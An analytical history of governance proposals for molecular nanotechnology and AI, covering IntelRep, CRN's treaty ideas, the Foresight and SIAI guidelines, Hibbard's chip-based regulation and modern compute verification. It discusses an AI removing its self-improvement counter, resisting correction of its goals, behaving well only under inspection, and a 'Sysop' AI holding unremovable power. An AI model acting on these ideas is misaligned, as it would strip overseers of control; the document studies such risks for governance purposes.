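Rothblatt, a satellite entrepreneur, gave a more concrete proposal at the same 2005 workshop. She based it on Intelsat, the treaty organisation through which countries had jointly owned communications satellites. Her version, IntelRep (the International Self-Replicating Technology Organization), would hold the exclusive worldwide right to produce self-replicators.

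Rothblatt began with three conditions for any technology that might help some people while endangering others. The technology should benefit the worst-off most, everyone it might affect should consent directly or through representatives, and the system should be able to pay for its own compliance checks. She drew on the philosophers John Rawls, who wrote about fair institutions, and Jürgen Habermas, who held that policies need the agreement of the people they affect. Self-replicating machines for disaster relief could meet the first condition because disaster victims would benefit most. Meeting the other two would require an organisation that could represent those people and monitor the machines.

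Any country or company could join IntelRep. A country would receive a small share for signing the treaty and could buy more. Rothblatt imagined the United States buying 20 to 30 per cent. IntelRep would sell replicators' products to its members, who would resell them at home, as national companies had resold Intelsat's satellite services. In return, each member would enforce IntelRep's exclusive right within its borders and let the organisation monitor companies working on molecular nanotechnology.

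IntelRep would run competing laboratories in Asia, in the Americas and in Europe or Africa. Rothblatt hoped the competition would keep the research moving despite the monopoly. She suggested that leading companies and groups such as CRN draft a treaty that could take effect after a few countries had signed. Once the United States, Britain and China joined, she expected almost every other country to follow.

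The plan gives governments a reason to join, which Treder's plan largely lacks. Members would get training, products to sell and perhaps a laboratory. IntelRep could also pay its inspectors out of sales, so it would not depend on yearly contributions from states that might prefer weak inspections. But because IntelRep would both sell replicators and police them, its inspectors would be protecting both the public and their employer's profits. Phoenix warned against this kind of hybrid organisation.

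IntelRep's exclusive right also depends on the definition of a self-replicator. Treder distinguished free-living machines that replicate themselves from the "guided replication" of a nanofactory, which makes another factory only when someone tells it to. If IntelRep controlled only free-living replicators, its right would not cover the nanofactories that CRN considered the main military danger. Including nanofactories would give IntelRep the exclusive right to make the machines that might produce most of the world's goods. Rothblatt's comparison with Intelsat fits the narrower right better, since satellites were one industry among many.

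### Membership and inspection

Both plans need the most capable countries to join, but those countries have the least reason to, because a state that expects to build the first nanofactory would give up a decisive military lead by signing. A state without a programme would give up little and gain access to the technology. CRN told Cascio that any nation able to support a space programme could probably do substantial research towards molecular manufacturing, so a treaty with few signatories would leave out many possible developers.

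The journalist Douglas Mulhall liked Rothblatt's plan, but in *Cryonic Enabling Technology and the Bioweapons Risk* (2009) he wrote that dictatorships do not follow the rules and that national security conflicts with scientific openness in every country. Companies also keep their work secret until they can protect an invention.

Inspectors would also face the problem Drexler and Reynolds had described, that nanotechnology needs no facility as conspicuous as a uranium enrichment plant. Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba made the same point about biotechnology in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. The International Atomic Energy Agency can monitor more than a thousand nuclear facilities, but they doubted that large-scale inspection would help much with a technology that was cheap, small and spreading. A penny-sized nanofactory would be at least as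 easy to hide as a biology laboratory.

Nouri and Chyba also described how slowly governments had acted. Work on inspection rules for the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention began only in 1991. In 2001 the United States withdrew its support, arguing that the rules would not verify compliance and would put national security and business secrets at risk. Treder's estimate of twenty years for a much more powerful body therefore looks optimistic.

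The Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction* proposed extending the existing arms-control and non-proliferation system to weapons based on nanotechnology instead of creating a new international body. This would avoid years of institution-building, but diplomats would still have to solve the inspection problem, and the approach would not address patents, poverty or lost jobs.

Phoenix made a more modest argument for imperfect rules in an online debate at the Foresight Institute. He suggested that regulation might be useful in the short term because it would allow time to prepare defences, education and surveillance. Another participant expected governments to pass laws but enforce them selectively. Both could be right, since a weakly enforced law may still slow developers who want to stay respectable.

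### The incentive to defect

A country's leaders are tempted to cheat on the treaty whether or not other countries obey it, unless they expect to be caught or to gain little. If every other country obeys, a country that secretly builds a nanofactory gains a monopoly. If others are cheating, a country that obeys will be defenceless against them.

A joint programme would reduce the gain from cheating more than a ban would. Treder expected a nanofactory to copy itself in about a day. If the international programme and a cheater both doubled their factories daily, and the programme had started a week earlier, it would have 128 factories for every one the cheater had. Supplies of power and raw material would soon limit both sides, but the cheater would face armed opponents, which it would not under a ban.

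By the same calculation, a cheat that got a week ahead would have the advantage, so the international programme would have to move fast and succeed before any other. Its members might have to close their national programmes before they knew whether the joint one would work. The programme would also have to be willing to use its factories against a cheat. In effect, CRN would have given the treaty organisation the overwhelming lead that Drexler had wanted for the democracies. Rivals might trust an international body more than they trusted the United States, but they would still want to know who commanded it.

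### The danger of an oppressive administration

CRN's Treder and Phoenix listed "worldwide oppressive governance" among the risks of molecular manufacturing, alongside global war. CRN believed the technology would allow someone to build a surveillance system that tracked all six billion people then alive, and an administration could use such a system to oppress people.

Oppression could also develop without anyone planning it. Nanotechnology Now's *Risks and Benefits of Molecular Manufacturing* describes a sequence in which governments and businesses first restrict the technology to keep control of it. A black market then supplies ordinary people with the products they want, but it also supplies criminals, and the authorities respond with more repression. Phoenix wrote in 2003 that once weapons had spread, stopping guerrillas from using them would require inspecting "literally every cubic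 millimeter" or keeping whole populations under constant surveillance.

Phoenix's nanotechnology police would need broad powers to use force on "random people or property", because an outbreak of dangerous devices could start anywhere. He called it crucial that the police be incorruptible, and relied on guardian rules such as shunning trade to keep them so. Those rules protect mainly against bribery. An officer who takes no bribes could still abuse his power, and loyalty and obedience, which are also guardian virtues, would make it harder for colleagues to stop him. Phoenix wanted commercial and volunteer organisations to balance the guardians, but only the guardians would be allowed to use force.

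His better safeguard was to reduce the need for repression by giving people most of what they wanted legally, as Drexler hoped to do with limited assemblers. The police would then also have fewer places to search. This would satisfy people who wanted water filters or computers, but it wouldn't stop a government or terrorist group from seeking the forbidden products, so some intrusive policing would remain.

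Neither CRN nor Rothblatt worked out who could remove the head of the administration or hear appeals against its decisions. Rothblatt's requirement of consent comes closest to an answer, but governments, including unelected ones, would give that consent for their people. If votes in IntelRep were allocated by shares, the countries that could afford the most shares would have the most say over a technology meant to help the worst off.

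### Max More's objections and CRN's middle position

The philosopher Max More, who chaired the Extropy Institute, spoke at the same workshop as Treder and argued against this kind of regulation. He proposed a "proactionary principle", under which people would place a high value on the freedom to innovate and weigh the downsides of restricting a technology as carefully as the downsides of allowing it.

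More thought regulators were biased towards saying no, because officials may lose their jobs if they approve a drug that harms people, but hardly anyone finds out if they block one that would have saved lives. His example of a harmful approval was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. It is a poor example because the US Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug, which spared most American families. The bias may still be real, but it is easier to defend when a wrong approval could be catastrophic and irreversible, as CRN feared.

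More made two further objections to global regulation. He argued that terrorists would not submit their devices to the United Nations for approval, so rules would be least effective against the most dangerous users. He also argued that a global regulator might impose the most restrictive country's policies on everyone, including poor countries that would sensibly accept more risk in exchange for growth. He preferred industry standards, self-regulation, public report cards and pressure from ethical investors.

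More's point about terrorists is a valid objection to a system that only reviews products. It is weaker against CRN's plan, in which a lock in the factory blocks unapproved designs, so a terrorist would have to defeat the lock or find another factory. It also applies to More's own alternatives, which include a report card that a terrorist would not fill in. His worry about uniform rules is harder to answer, because the argument for a world administration, that one lax country could endanger everyone, also pushes every country towards the strictest standard.

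CRN did not publish a direct reply to More, but it had already taken a position between his and Joy's. In February 2003 it called both complete relinquishment and "entirely unfettered development" dangerous. Three years later Cascio, who favoured openness, argued to CRN that top-down controls would drive the worst uses underground and mainly burden ordinary people. CRN answered that a nanofactory could do so many kinds of harm that some regulation was necessary, and that blanket permission and blanket restriction would both impose "extremely high costs and risks".

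CRN agreed with More about much of the harm restriction could do. It thought that unnecessary safety rules, military secrecy or patents could lead to millions of avoidable deaths. It also rejected the strict form of the precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might pose a risk, because it ignores the risks of doing nothing. CRN accepted an active form, which calls for choosing the least risky option that people can realistically carry out.

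CRN doubted that complete control would be safe even if it were achievable. It told Cascio that a planet-wide dictatorship with the technology locked down would probably prevent hobbyists from releasing grey goo, but that nobody could count on the people in power not being "insanely stupid". CRN thought that even if only a thousand people or groups had access, the danger of disastrous abuse would be substantial, and everyone else would be at their mercy. It was not certain that a million users, or even a billion, would make the danger much worse.

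This is a surprising concession from an advocate of restricted nanofactories. If a billion users are not much more dangerous than a thousand, there is less reason to accept the drawbacks of strict licensing. CRN still supported controls, and said the world needed much more research on how dangerous criminals and rebellious hobbyists would be. Without that research, it could reject both extremes but could not work out how strict the rules in between should be.

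### What became of the plans and of CRN

CRN announced its task force in August 2005 and recruited more than 60 experts. Their first project was a set of about twenty essays on their greatest concerns, including a few on AI. An academic journal began publishing the essays in March 2006. They covered the first step of Treder's plan, describing the problems, and were still far from a draft treaty.

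Treder (2008) looked back on the proposal in *Nanotechnology and the Potential for Global Governance*, recalling that most people had dismissed CRN's early ideas as "unachievable, ill-advised, or both". He was cautiously optimistic because industry and governments had begun to discuss standards for existing nanomaterials. He also saw growing support for the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other countries may step in when a government fails to protect its own people. When he wrote in May, a cyclone had just devastated Burma, whose generals were reportedly keeping aid from the worst-hit areas, and people were discussing a UN-sanctioned intervention.

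Neither development was strong evidence that states would accept a nanofactory authority. Standards for nanomaterials do not require a government to give up a weapon, and the United Nations did not authorise an intervention in Burma. Treder himself now thought an international administration "may not prove to be necessary in the end", though he wanted the world to gain experience of managing global problems together in case one was needed.

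Rothblatt's proposal got no further. Mulhall wrote in 2009 that he had seen nothing better since, but had "yet to see anybody take this and run with it". He complained that CRN, Foresight and the Singularity Institute all discussed the risks but did little about them, while regulators concentrated on nanoparticles. He suggested that Rothblatt's own organisation, Terasem, send an outline of the treaty to every government.

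CRN never became large enough to lead such a campaign. It had no paid staff, and its founders had given up paid careers to run it. In the 2006 interview they asked for donations and said that CRN needed to grow quickly. By September 2008 it described itself as a virtual organisation with more than 100 volunteers and a small team of coordinators. In 2015 Open Philanthropy found only a few small non-profits working explicitly on the technology and its policy. Snodin (2021), in *Nanotechnology*, still thought that a mature form of the technology could allow highly destructive weapons and extremely powerful surveillance, but did not count the products of current research as a global catastrophic risk.

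## Guidelines for Friendly AI and the problem of checking compliance

The Singularity Institute worked out its policy on AI before CRN existed. The obvious model in early 2001 was the Foresight Guidelines, which had been public for less than a year. That April, Yudkowsky told Wired News that he wanted his institute's guidelines on Friendly AI to become the equivalent of the Foresight Guidelines. *Creating Friendly AI*, published in June, explained the theory behind the institute's guidelines.

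Like Foresight, the institute was writing rules for a technology that did not yet exist. In *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Wired News reporter, Declan McCullagh, that the institute had no code and was begging for money to start writing some. He also wished the article had included the sentence "Friendliness is not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do". Foresight's technical rules imposed limits on devices that had no goals of their own. An inspector can look for a built-in limit, but it is much harder to inspect what an AI wants.

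### What the guidelines asked of developers

The SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI set out the institute's recommendations for developers. According to Yudkowsky's preface to the paper, they included design features that projects might soon need so that later safety work would fit their systems. Several recommendations concerned the AI's "supergoal", the ultimate aim that gives its other goals their importance. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objected to the wording of four of them. The third covered changes to the supergoal, the fourth relied on the words "valid" and "good", the fifth required the AI to model the process that had created it, and the seventh relied on the word "mistaken".

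These recommendations assume that programmers will make errors, so an AI should be able to correct its own goals. Suppose programmers tell a young AI that Friendliness means relieving pain, and forget to mention consent. If the AI treats this as the definition of its goal, it has a reason to resist any correction, because a changed goal would by definition be the wrong one. Alex_Altair's Alignment Forum summary of the paper, *Creating Friendly AI*, describes Yudkowsky's alternative, in which the AI treats what the programmers say as evidence about Friendliness and a correction as better evidence. An AI that also understands how it came to have its goals could find mistakes in its makers' method as well as in what they told it.

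Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought the undefined words left a loophole. A company could define "good" as profitable, a government could define it as militarily useful, and each could still claim to have followed the guidelines. He wanted a public agency to monitor AI development and enforce regulations.

Yudkowsky agreed that the theory was incomplete, but replied that the guidelines were never meant to force programmers to do anything. He thought it would be hard to teach the method even to people who cooperated wholeheartedly. He also wrote that no guidelines he could produce would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the subject well enough to have written them from scratch.

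That is a severe limitation for a document modelled on Foresight's. An engineer can encrypt a replicator's plans without knowing much about evolution, so Foresight's rule can protect people even when a developer doesn't fully understand it. By Yudkowsky's account, the SIAI Guidelines could not protect people in that case. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) credited the institute's next theory with no longer depending on the undefined words, though he thought it still gave too little attention to politics.

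### The controlled ascent

*Creating Friendly AI* also recommended that developers build in a way to slow the AI down. Yudkowsky was worried about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI that can rewrite its own code quickly improves far past the human level. When this becomes possible depends on the available computing power and the AI's skill at reprogramming itself, so it could happen before the programmers have taught the AI enough about Friendliness. In a "controlled ascent", the AI temporarily holds off on improving itself while the programmers catch up.

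The simplest version is a counter of unconfirmed improvements. Yudkowsky imagined a primitive program that normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day. The programmers regularly confirm that they have reviewed the recent changes and that the program still seems sound. If 50,000 improvements accumulate without confirmation, the program stops improving itself and calls the programmers. If the count reaches 51,000 anyway, the program saves its state and shuts down.

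At the normal rate, only 14,000 improvements accumulate during a two-week holiday, so the programmers' absence won't set off the alarm. But the program must check the counter after every improvement, because an hourly check might come too late. If the rate doubled every hour from its normal level, the count would reach 50,000 in about ten hours, and the next 1,000 improvements would take less than two minutes.

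Yudkowsky called the counter makeshift. It counts improvements but doesn't measure their quality, and an AI might become generally intelligent before the counter reached 50,000. The AI might also remove the counter, mistaking it for a bug. A more mature AI would notice that something had switched off its self-improvement and might object unless it understood why.

He therefore wanted the AI to have its own reason to slow down, namely that too much improvement without outside guidance might make it less Friendly. For an AI at an intermediate stage, he suggested using both methods. The AI would have the goals of stopping its improvement at 50,000 and shutting down at 51,000. If those goals failed, a separate emergency program would shut it down at 51,050.

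Competition would limit how long any pause could last. Yudkowsky wanted a controlled ascent to be fast enough that a careful project would not lose its lead to one that ignored Friendliness.

### How the two sets of rules compare

| | Foresight Guidelines, version 3.7 | SIAI Guidelines and *Creating Friendly AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Design features | Replicators that cannot copy themselves in the wild, depend on artificial "vitamins" or broadcast commands, and carry encrypted plans | An AI that can correct its goals, understands how it acquired them and pauses its own improvement |
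| Access to the technology | Where possible, only responsible actors who have agreed to the rules | No restriction; the institute tries to persuade every project to adopt Friendly AI |
| Liability | Legal liability for misuse, criminal prosecution where appropriate, insurance discounts for compliance | None proposed |
| Enforcement | Laboratory certification, random inspections, professional pressure and stiff penalties | Informal pressure from people who understand the theory |

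The institute borrowed the idea of design rules that developers would adopt voluntarily, but left out nearly everything Foresight had added to discourage developers from refusing them. Leaving out liability is understandable for the worst case, since nobody would be left to sue if a hostile AI wiped out humanity. But the paper also discusses AIs of roughly human ability working in an ordinary economy, where accidents could be small enough for courts to handle.

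The two groups also differed about openness in an emergency. Foresight's drafters suggested random open inspections. Yudkowsky wrote that if a project was in the middle of a hard takeoff, he would want it to call the Singularity Institute's "Friendship Evangelist" and nobody else, not even him. He feared that publicity could start a global panic. Under his plan, outsiders would have had no way to check what the project or the institute was doing.

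### The verifiability argument

The Singularity Institute's April draft had already put a minus sign beside regulation in its table of contents. In the finished paper, Yudkowsky explained part of the reason by comparing his theory with the Foresight Guidelines. His argument has four steps:

1. It is relatively easy to verify that a developer has followed Foresight's rule on encrypting a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it.
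2. It would be harder, but possible, to verify that an AI has the structural features that *Creating Friendly AI* recommends.
3. There is no apparent way to verify that a project has maintained "unity of will", or that its programmers have avoided rationalisation.
4. Nobody can write a law that a court could objectively enforce and that would also guarantee a Friendly AI.

He concluded that informal pressure was "strongly preferable to formal requirements". Lists of design features, test problems and performance measures could help people judge a project but not replace their judgement.

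Unity of will means that the programmers and the AI work together on the AI's safety. According to Alex_Altair's summary, this requires the programmers to stop seeing the AI as an opponent. Rationalisation by the programmers matters because a young AI has to take some statements on trust, such as the claim that a pause will make it more Friendly. If the programmers' stated reasons are not their real ones, the AI may discover this when it is more intelligent and doubt everything else they taught it.

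Yudkowsky supported the third step with examples of misleading appearances. Some developers had advertised AIs as having the same parallel architecture as the human brain, which an earthworm's brain also has. He also compared a Friendliness law to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into parts that people can understand and change separately. Programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that looked modular but probably wasn't.

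### Checking a blueprint, in the open and in hiding

Foresight's rule is easy to check only if the developer cooperates. An inspector who has a replicator's encrypted plans and the key can change one bit, decrypt the plans and see whether they have turned into nonsense. Without the key, the inspector cannot tell by looking, because plans encrypted with a cipher that spreads an error look as random as plans encrypted with one that confines it to a single bit. The inspector could instead damage the plans inside a working machine and see whether it still copied itself, but that would mean deliberately running a mutant replicator. A developer could also show the inspector one design while building another.

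An inspector could not test a machine in a hidden laboratory, and Drexler and Reynolds had both argued that such a laboratory would be hard to find. *Nanotechnology: Six Lessons from Sept. 11*, an essay from Foresight's own community, acknowledged that the Guidelines mainly addressed accidents and called deliberate abuse the harder problem. The encryption rule mainly addresses accidents, and a careful developer would want its protection anyway.

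Nuclear inspectors face both difficulties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency as verifying that a country's declarations are correct and complete. A declaration is correct if the facilities on it are as the country describes them, and complete if it leaves none out. Yudkowsky's comparison is about correctness. Inspectors who can examine a project will find it easier to check for an encrypted blueprint than for unity of will. But a secret replicator laboratory would be about as hard to find as a secret AI project.

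Yudkowsky also compared one of Foresight's most checkable rules with the least checkable parts of his own theory. But Foresight also asked developers to "consider systematically the environmental consequences" of their work, which nobody could verify by taking a machine apart. An inspector could check Yudkowsky's improvements counter fairly easily, by feeding it 50,000 simulated improvements and seeing whether the program stopped. He wanted a counter in every self-improving system, however primitive, and thought that building one required no new research. A law requiring counters in primitive systems would therefore have been about as enforceable as a law requiring encrypted blueprints.

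His point about unity of will is stronger. Courts judge people's honesty from documents and testimony, so a programmer's motives are not completely beyond proof. But people who rationalise usually deceive themselves too, and would sincerely deny it in court.

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* considers AI systems used by the executive branch of the US government. It argues that legislators could assess a particular system's character much as they assess a nominee at a confirmation hearing, and that they should not try to write a general definition of "good character" for AI. The law would require the hearing but leave the judgement to legislators. This falls between Yudkowsky's informal pressure and a checklist, but the people holding the hearing would need to understand the system, and the system would need to behave honestly during it.

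### Whether a law has to guarantee friendliness

Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the undefended assumption that a law is worth having only if obeying it guarantees a Friendly AI. Few safety laws could meet that standard. The Foresight Guidelines point out that people still abuse cars, and that society has responded by making cars safer, holding drivers responsible and requiring them to buy insurance.

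He did not hold his own safeguards to the same standard. He thought a correctable goal of Friendliness and an improvements counter linked to a shutdown would give an AI a "nonzero chance" of getting through a hard takeoff safely. He recommended them even for a project that took no other precautions. A law requiring careless projects to adopt these measures would also improve the odds, unless its harms outweighed the benefit.

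Such harm is possible. LawAI calls it "governance misspecification" when a legal rule relies on a proxy for its real purpose and the proxy fails. If a law required every AI to have a module labelled "ethics", developers could all comply without making their systems safer, and the public might trust those systems more. This is a good reason not to write laws that claim to certify an AI's goals, but a weaker objection to laws with more modest aims.

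Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act sets a modest requirement that providers of the most powerful general-purpose models track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. A model may still have dangerous goals even if its provider files every report on time, but regulators can learn from the reports what has gone wrong so far. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the scope of even this duty is legally uncertain and depends heavily on one definition.

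### Hibbard's enforceable regulation

In May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, specific enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity. He said that no advocate of AI regulation had yet been able to do so. Hibbard answered three days later with a rule about goals and a plan for enforcing it through hardware.

The rule applied to any machine that could learn and could perform more than a certain number of operations a second, which Hibbard guessed might be 10^15. Such a machine's only initial value would have to be human happiness. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and the machine would learn to increase what that program measured.

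Yudkowsky replied that an AI could satisfy this rule with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The rule would seem to work as long as the AI lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or expected to lose if it tried. Hibbard answered that any truly intelligent AI would come to associate happiness with things like family life, freedom and good health. But an AI could understand what makes people happy and still pursue whatever its measuring program rewarded. The example supports Yudkowsky's fourth step, since a developer could obey the law completely and still produce a catastrophe. It also shows why good behaviour under inspection might not be enough to show that an AI is safe.

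The hardware plan did not depend on the happiness measure. Hibbard observed that chips were widely available but chip factories were not, so governments could require manufacturers to build a detector into every powerful chip. If someone linked many of these chips to work on a single problem without an inspection certificate, the chips would stop working. The most powerful chips would go only to certified computing centres. Licensed private projects would have inspectors on their design teams, and an international body like the nuclear agency would coordinate the inspections.

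Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of law enforcement and listed several ways the plan could fail. Someone might build human-level AI that needed only 10^11 operations a second, or a dictator might buy a million game consoles. His numbers are now far out of date, because a single high-end AI chip performs more than 10^15 low-precision operations a second. But he had answered Yudkowsky's challenge by proposing something an inspector could measure without understanding the AI.

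### Verifying chips and training runs

Later research on AI agreements has developed the same idea in much more detail. Developers now train a large model by running many connected chips for weeks or months to process huge amounts of data. Inspectors can count the chips, and researchers have proposed ways to estimate how much computing a developer used to train a particular model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites several of these methods, along with proposals for building controls into the chips themselves.

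*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how a country could show that its chips were not part of a large training run. Inspectors should learn as little as possible about what the chips were doing, because the work might involve trade secrets or military plans. The method would also have to work even against highly competent cheaters.

One possibility is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. Chips training a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips running a finished one, so slow connections could allow people to use AI while preventing them from training a big new model. The paper considers this harder to fake than other simple measurements and probably feasible with existing technology, but also finds many drawbacks.

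Inspectors can also rerun some of a data centre's work. The operator records what its chips have done, and the inspectors check whether they get the same results. If the operator has falsified 1 per cent of the records, inspectors who rerun 300 pieces of work chosen at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.01 per cent are false, the chance falls to about 3 per cent, but so few false records would not hide much training. Special hardware could let inspectors verify the code without seeing it. According to the paper, rerunning and code analysis are likely to be effective.

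These methods work less well against small or scattered projects. If a treaty exempted data centres with fewer than 1,000 chips, a cheat could connect twenty centres of 900 chips each and train a model on 18,000. Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a data centre a thousand times too small would be big enough in ten years. The paper therefore suggests that thresholds may need to be conservative, which would bring more ordinary computing under inspection.

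Inspectors using such methods could establish that known chips had not been used in a forbidden training run, or that a developer had stayed within an agreed limit, but not whether the resulting AI had good goals or whether its programmers had been honest with themselves. A model well below the limit could still be dangerous. Inspectors could also miss chips that a government had never declared, as Foresight's inspectors could have missed undeclared laboratories, although a large data centre is harder to conceal than a nanotechnology laboratory.

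Yudkowsky's own theory gives a reason to limit computing power. He argued in 2001 that more computing power makes AI easier to build without making Friendliness any easier. In 2003 he told Hibbard that the largest computers were dangerous because people who did not understand AI might create it by brute force. If he was right, a limit on computing power would reduce the danger without anyone having to verify unity of will, and would give people more time to work on Friendliness. He drew a different conclusion because he expected computing power to keep growing whatever governments did.

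## Regulate, renounce or build first: the Singularity Institute's choice

In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky compared three ways to influence how AI would develop. Governments could regulate it, humanity could relinquish it (as Joy had urged the year before), or people could pick the technology they wanted and help it arrive sooner. He recommended only the last, which he called selective support.

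He assumed that people can choose between changes but cannot prevent change altogether. He therefore judged each policy by whether it would speed up Friendly AI relative to unfriendly AI, nanotechnology and cheap computing power, or hold it back while the others kept advancing.

### Committees and unworkable rules

Yudkowsky doubted that courts could verify Friendliness, and he also expected legislators to choose the wrong rules. Almost every proposal he had heard would require some feature that the AI could never remove, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbidding robots to harm people. He thought people liked such rules because they sounded absolute. A legislator worried about a robot rebellion would probably see an AI's ability to correct its own goals as a loophole and ban it.

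Yudkowsky did not think a board of experts would do much better. To be of any use, the board would have to know more about Friendly AI than at least one of the leading projects, but it would impose its ideas on all of them. If there were ten projects and the board understood the subject better than two, its rules might improve those two and damage the other eight, including the one closest to success. He preferred to trust the researchers, because he expected the smartest of them to run the most advanced projects and thought they were also the most likely to make an AI Friendly.

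This trust is the weakest part of Yudkowsky's case. People can be skilled at building AI without caring about its effects, and competition rewards the skill more directly. Yudkowsky also believed that cheaper computing makes AI easier to build but no easier to make Friendly. If he was right, the protection he relied on would weaken every year.

He also objected on principle. He did not want Congress to enact even his own *Creating Friendly AI*, because writing one theory into law would slow efforts to improve it. He added that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" stops working as an argument once a second person makes it.

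### No united "we"

Yudkowsky distinguished "catalytic" technologies, such as AI and nanotechnology, from technologies like cloning. A ban on cloning can succeed even if a few researchers evade it, because its purpose is to keep cloning rare, but a ban on a catalytic technology fails if anyone develops it even once. For the same reason, Foresight's drafters dismissed a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective.

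Joy had written that "we" must give up these technologies. Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not united enough to act as a "we". If it were, it could more easily end world hunger or make every country a liberal democracy. He suggested that anyone who claimed they could halt progress in computing should first persuade every country to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. That is a fair test of complete renunciation but a harsh one for anything less, since governments have kept their nuclear weapons but only nine states have them.

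His other argument concerned Moore's law, the tendency of chips to double in power every couple of years. He pictured the intelligence needed to build AI as a line far above the ability of any researcher, which slowly descends as computers improve. Peaks below the line represent the best current projects, and when the line touches the highest peak, someone builds AI. A ban might remove the peaks in law-abiding countries, but the line would keep descending. It would reach states that ignored the ban, then smaller factions, then "a lone hacker in a basement". Eventually somebody might create AI by accident.

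If the necessary computing power cost $1 billion and its price halved every two years, it would cost about $1 million after twenty years and about $1,000 after forty. A ban would at first have to restrain only governments and large companies, but eventually it would have to cover almost every household. The falling price is a good reason to doubt that a ban could last forever, but a weaker reason to reject one for the first twenty years.

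Yudkowsky thought a failed ban would be worse than no ban. It would push AI projects out of public view, stop academics from spreading the theory of Friendly AI, and give the lead to people who ignored the law and probably Friendliness too. Chips would improve in the meantime, so whoever finally built AI would need to understand less about it.

More computing power would also make competition more dangerous. Ordinarily, Yudkowsky expected, Friendliness would take at most a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI, so a careful project would lose little time. With enough computing power, a careless project could evolve an AI by brute force and win easily. He thought humanity might then survive ten leading projects "but not a hundred". If each project independently had a 5 per cent chance of being careless, the chance of at least one careless project would be about 40 per cent among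 ten and over 99 per cent among a hundred.

### Selective support

Selective support did not require a majority. Persuading one programmer to work on Friendly AI would help a little, whereas campaigning for a law achieves nothing directly until the campaigners have enough power to pass it. The Singularity Institute followed this policy by starting its own Friendly AI project, spreading its theory and urging other projects to adopt it.

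It is difficult to attract support only for Friendly AI, because publicity about the power of AI also attracts people who want that power and do not care about Friendliness. Yudkowsky recognised that public approval would speed up AI in general, and counted this as an advantage if AI ought to come before other technologies.

The institute had begun with even less caution. Its present chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) that the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By his account, around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that are good for humanity. In 2001 Yudkowsky already treated Friendliness as something programmers had to design, but he still saw no benefit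 in delay.

### Why AI should come before nanotechnology

Yudkowsky decided whether AI or nanotechnology should be developed first by asking how far success with one would reduce the danger from the other. He also believed that AI was intrinsically safer, but he did not base his preference on that.

Invented numbers can illustrate the logic. If AI carries a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, nanotechnology carries 30 per cent, and neither affects the other, the chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 per cent, in either order. The order matters only if the first technology changes the risk from the second. If a Friendly AI would cut the nanotechnology risk to 5 per cent, the chance of survival with AI first rises to 47.5 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first and the powerful computers it makes possible raise the AI risk to 60 per cent, the chance falls to 28 per cent. In this example,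 AI should therefore come first even though it is the more dangerous technology.

Yudkowsky expected both effects because a Friendly AI could work on defences against nanotechnology and refuse to work on weapons, and because nanotechnology would provide enormous computing power, making unfriendly AI easier to build. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) doubted that people could build defences against nanotechnology in time by themselves, because attack usually takes less sophistication than defence. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and no shield can yet withstand a nuclear explosion.

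The argument leaves out the extra time that developing nanotechnology first could give researchers to study AI safety. With another thirty years, the AI risk might fall instead of rising. In the example, the two orders would be equally good if the AI risk fell to about 32 per cent. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that delaying research on Friendly AI would not make the problem any easier. That is true if nobody works on the problem during the delay, but delaying AI itself need not delay safety research.

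### An AI in place of institutions

CRN later wanted an international body to approve nanofactory designs, disable stolen factories and share the benefits of the technology. Yudkowsky had already imagined an AI doing similar jobs. His "Transition Guide" was a Friendly AI with abilities well above human level, which he thought would probably develop nanotechnology and become a "Sysop", a single operating system for all the matter in the Solar System.

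People living under the Sysop could do almost anything with the matter they owned, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error. A skilled owner might break the lock on one of CRN's nanofactories, but the Sysop would itself decide what was allowed and enforce it, and there would be no unrestricted machine to steal.

Yudkowsky thought the Sysop, a superintelligent AI with nanotechnology, would not care how much money anyone had and might offer each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the Solar System. To stop people from making so many copies of themselves that the copies lived in poverty, it could require a minimum amount of resources for each new person.

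He wanted one system because he thought many independent ones would be unsafe. He compared creating more superintelligences, each running its own territory, to turning over cards until the ace of spades appeared. Sooner or later, he argued, one would attack the others or torture people behind unbreakable defences. CRN wanted worldwide rules for a similar reason.

CRN also worried that the officials in charge might become corrupt or oppressive. Yudkowsky answered that people fear power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, and that an AI need not share this tendency. He saw no good reason for a Friendly AI to limit how much power it acquired or how fast. But he left the final decision to the AI. If it concluded that no single entity could be trusted with so much power, Friendliness would require several independent civilisations instead.

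This deals with bribery and ambition better than Phoenix's rules for guardians did, but it does not help if the AI's goals are wrong. CRN did not say who could remove the head of its administration, but nobody could remove a Sysop, so the safeguards would have to work before anyone switched the AI on. Because Yudkowsky rejected regulation, the programmers responsible for those safeguards would answer to no public authority.

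### The arithmetic of the lesser risk

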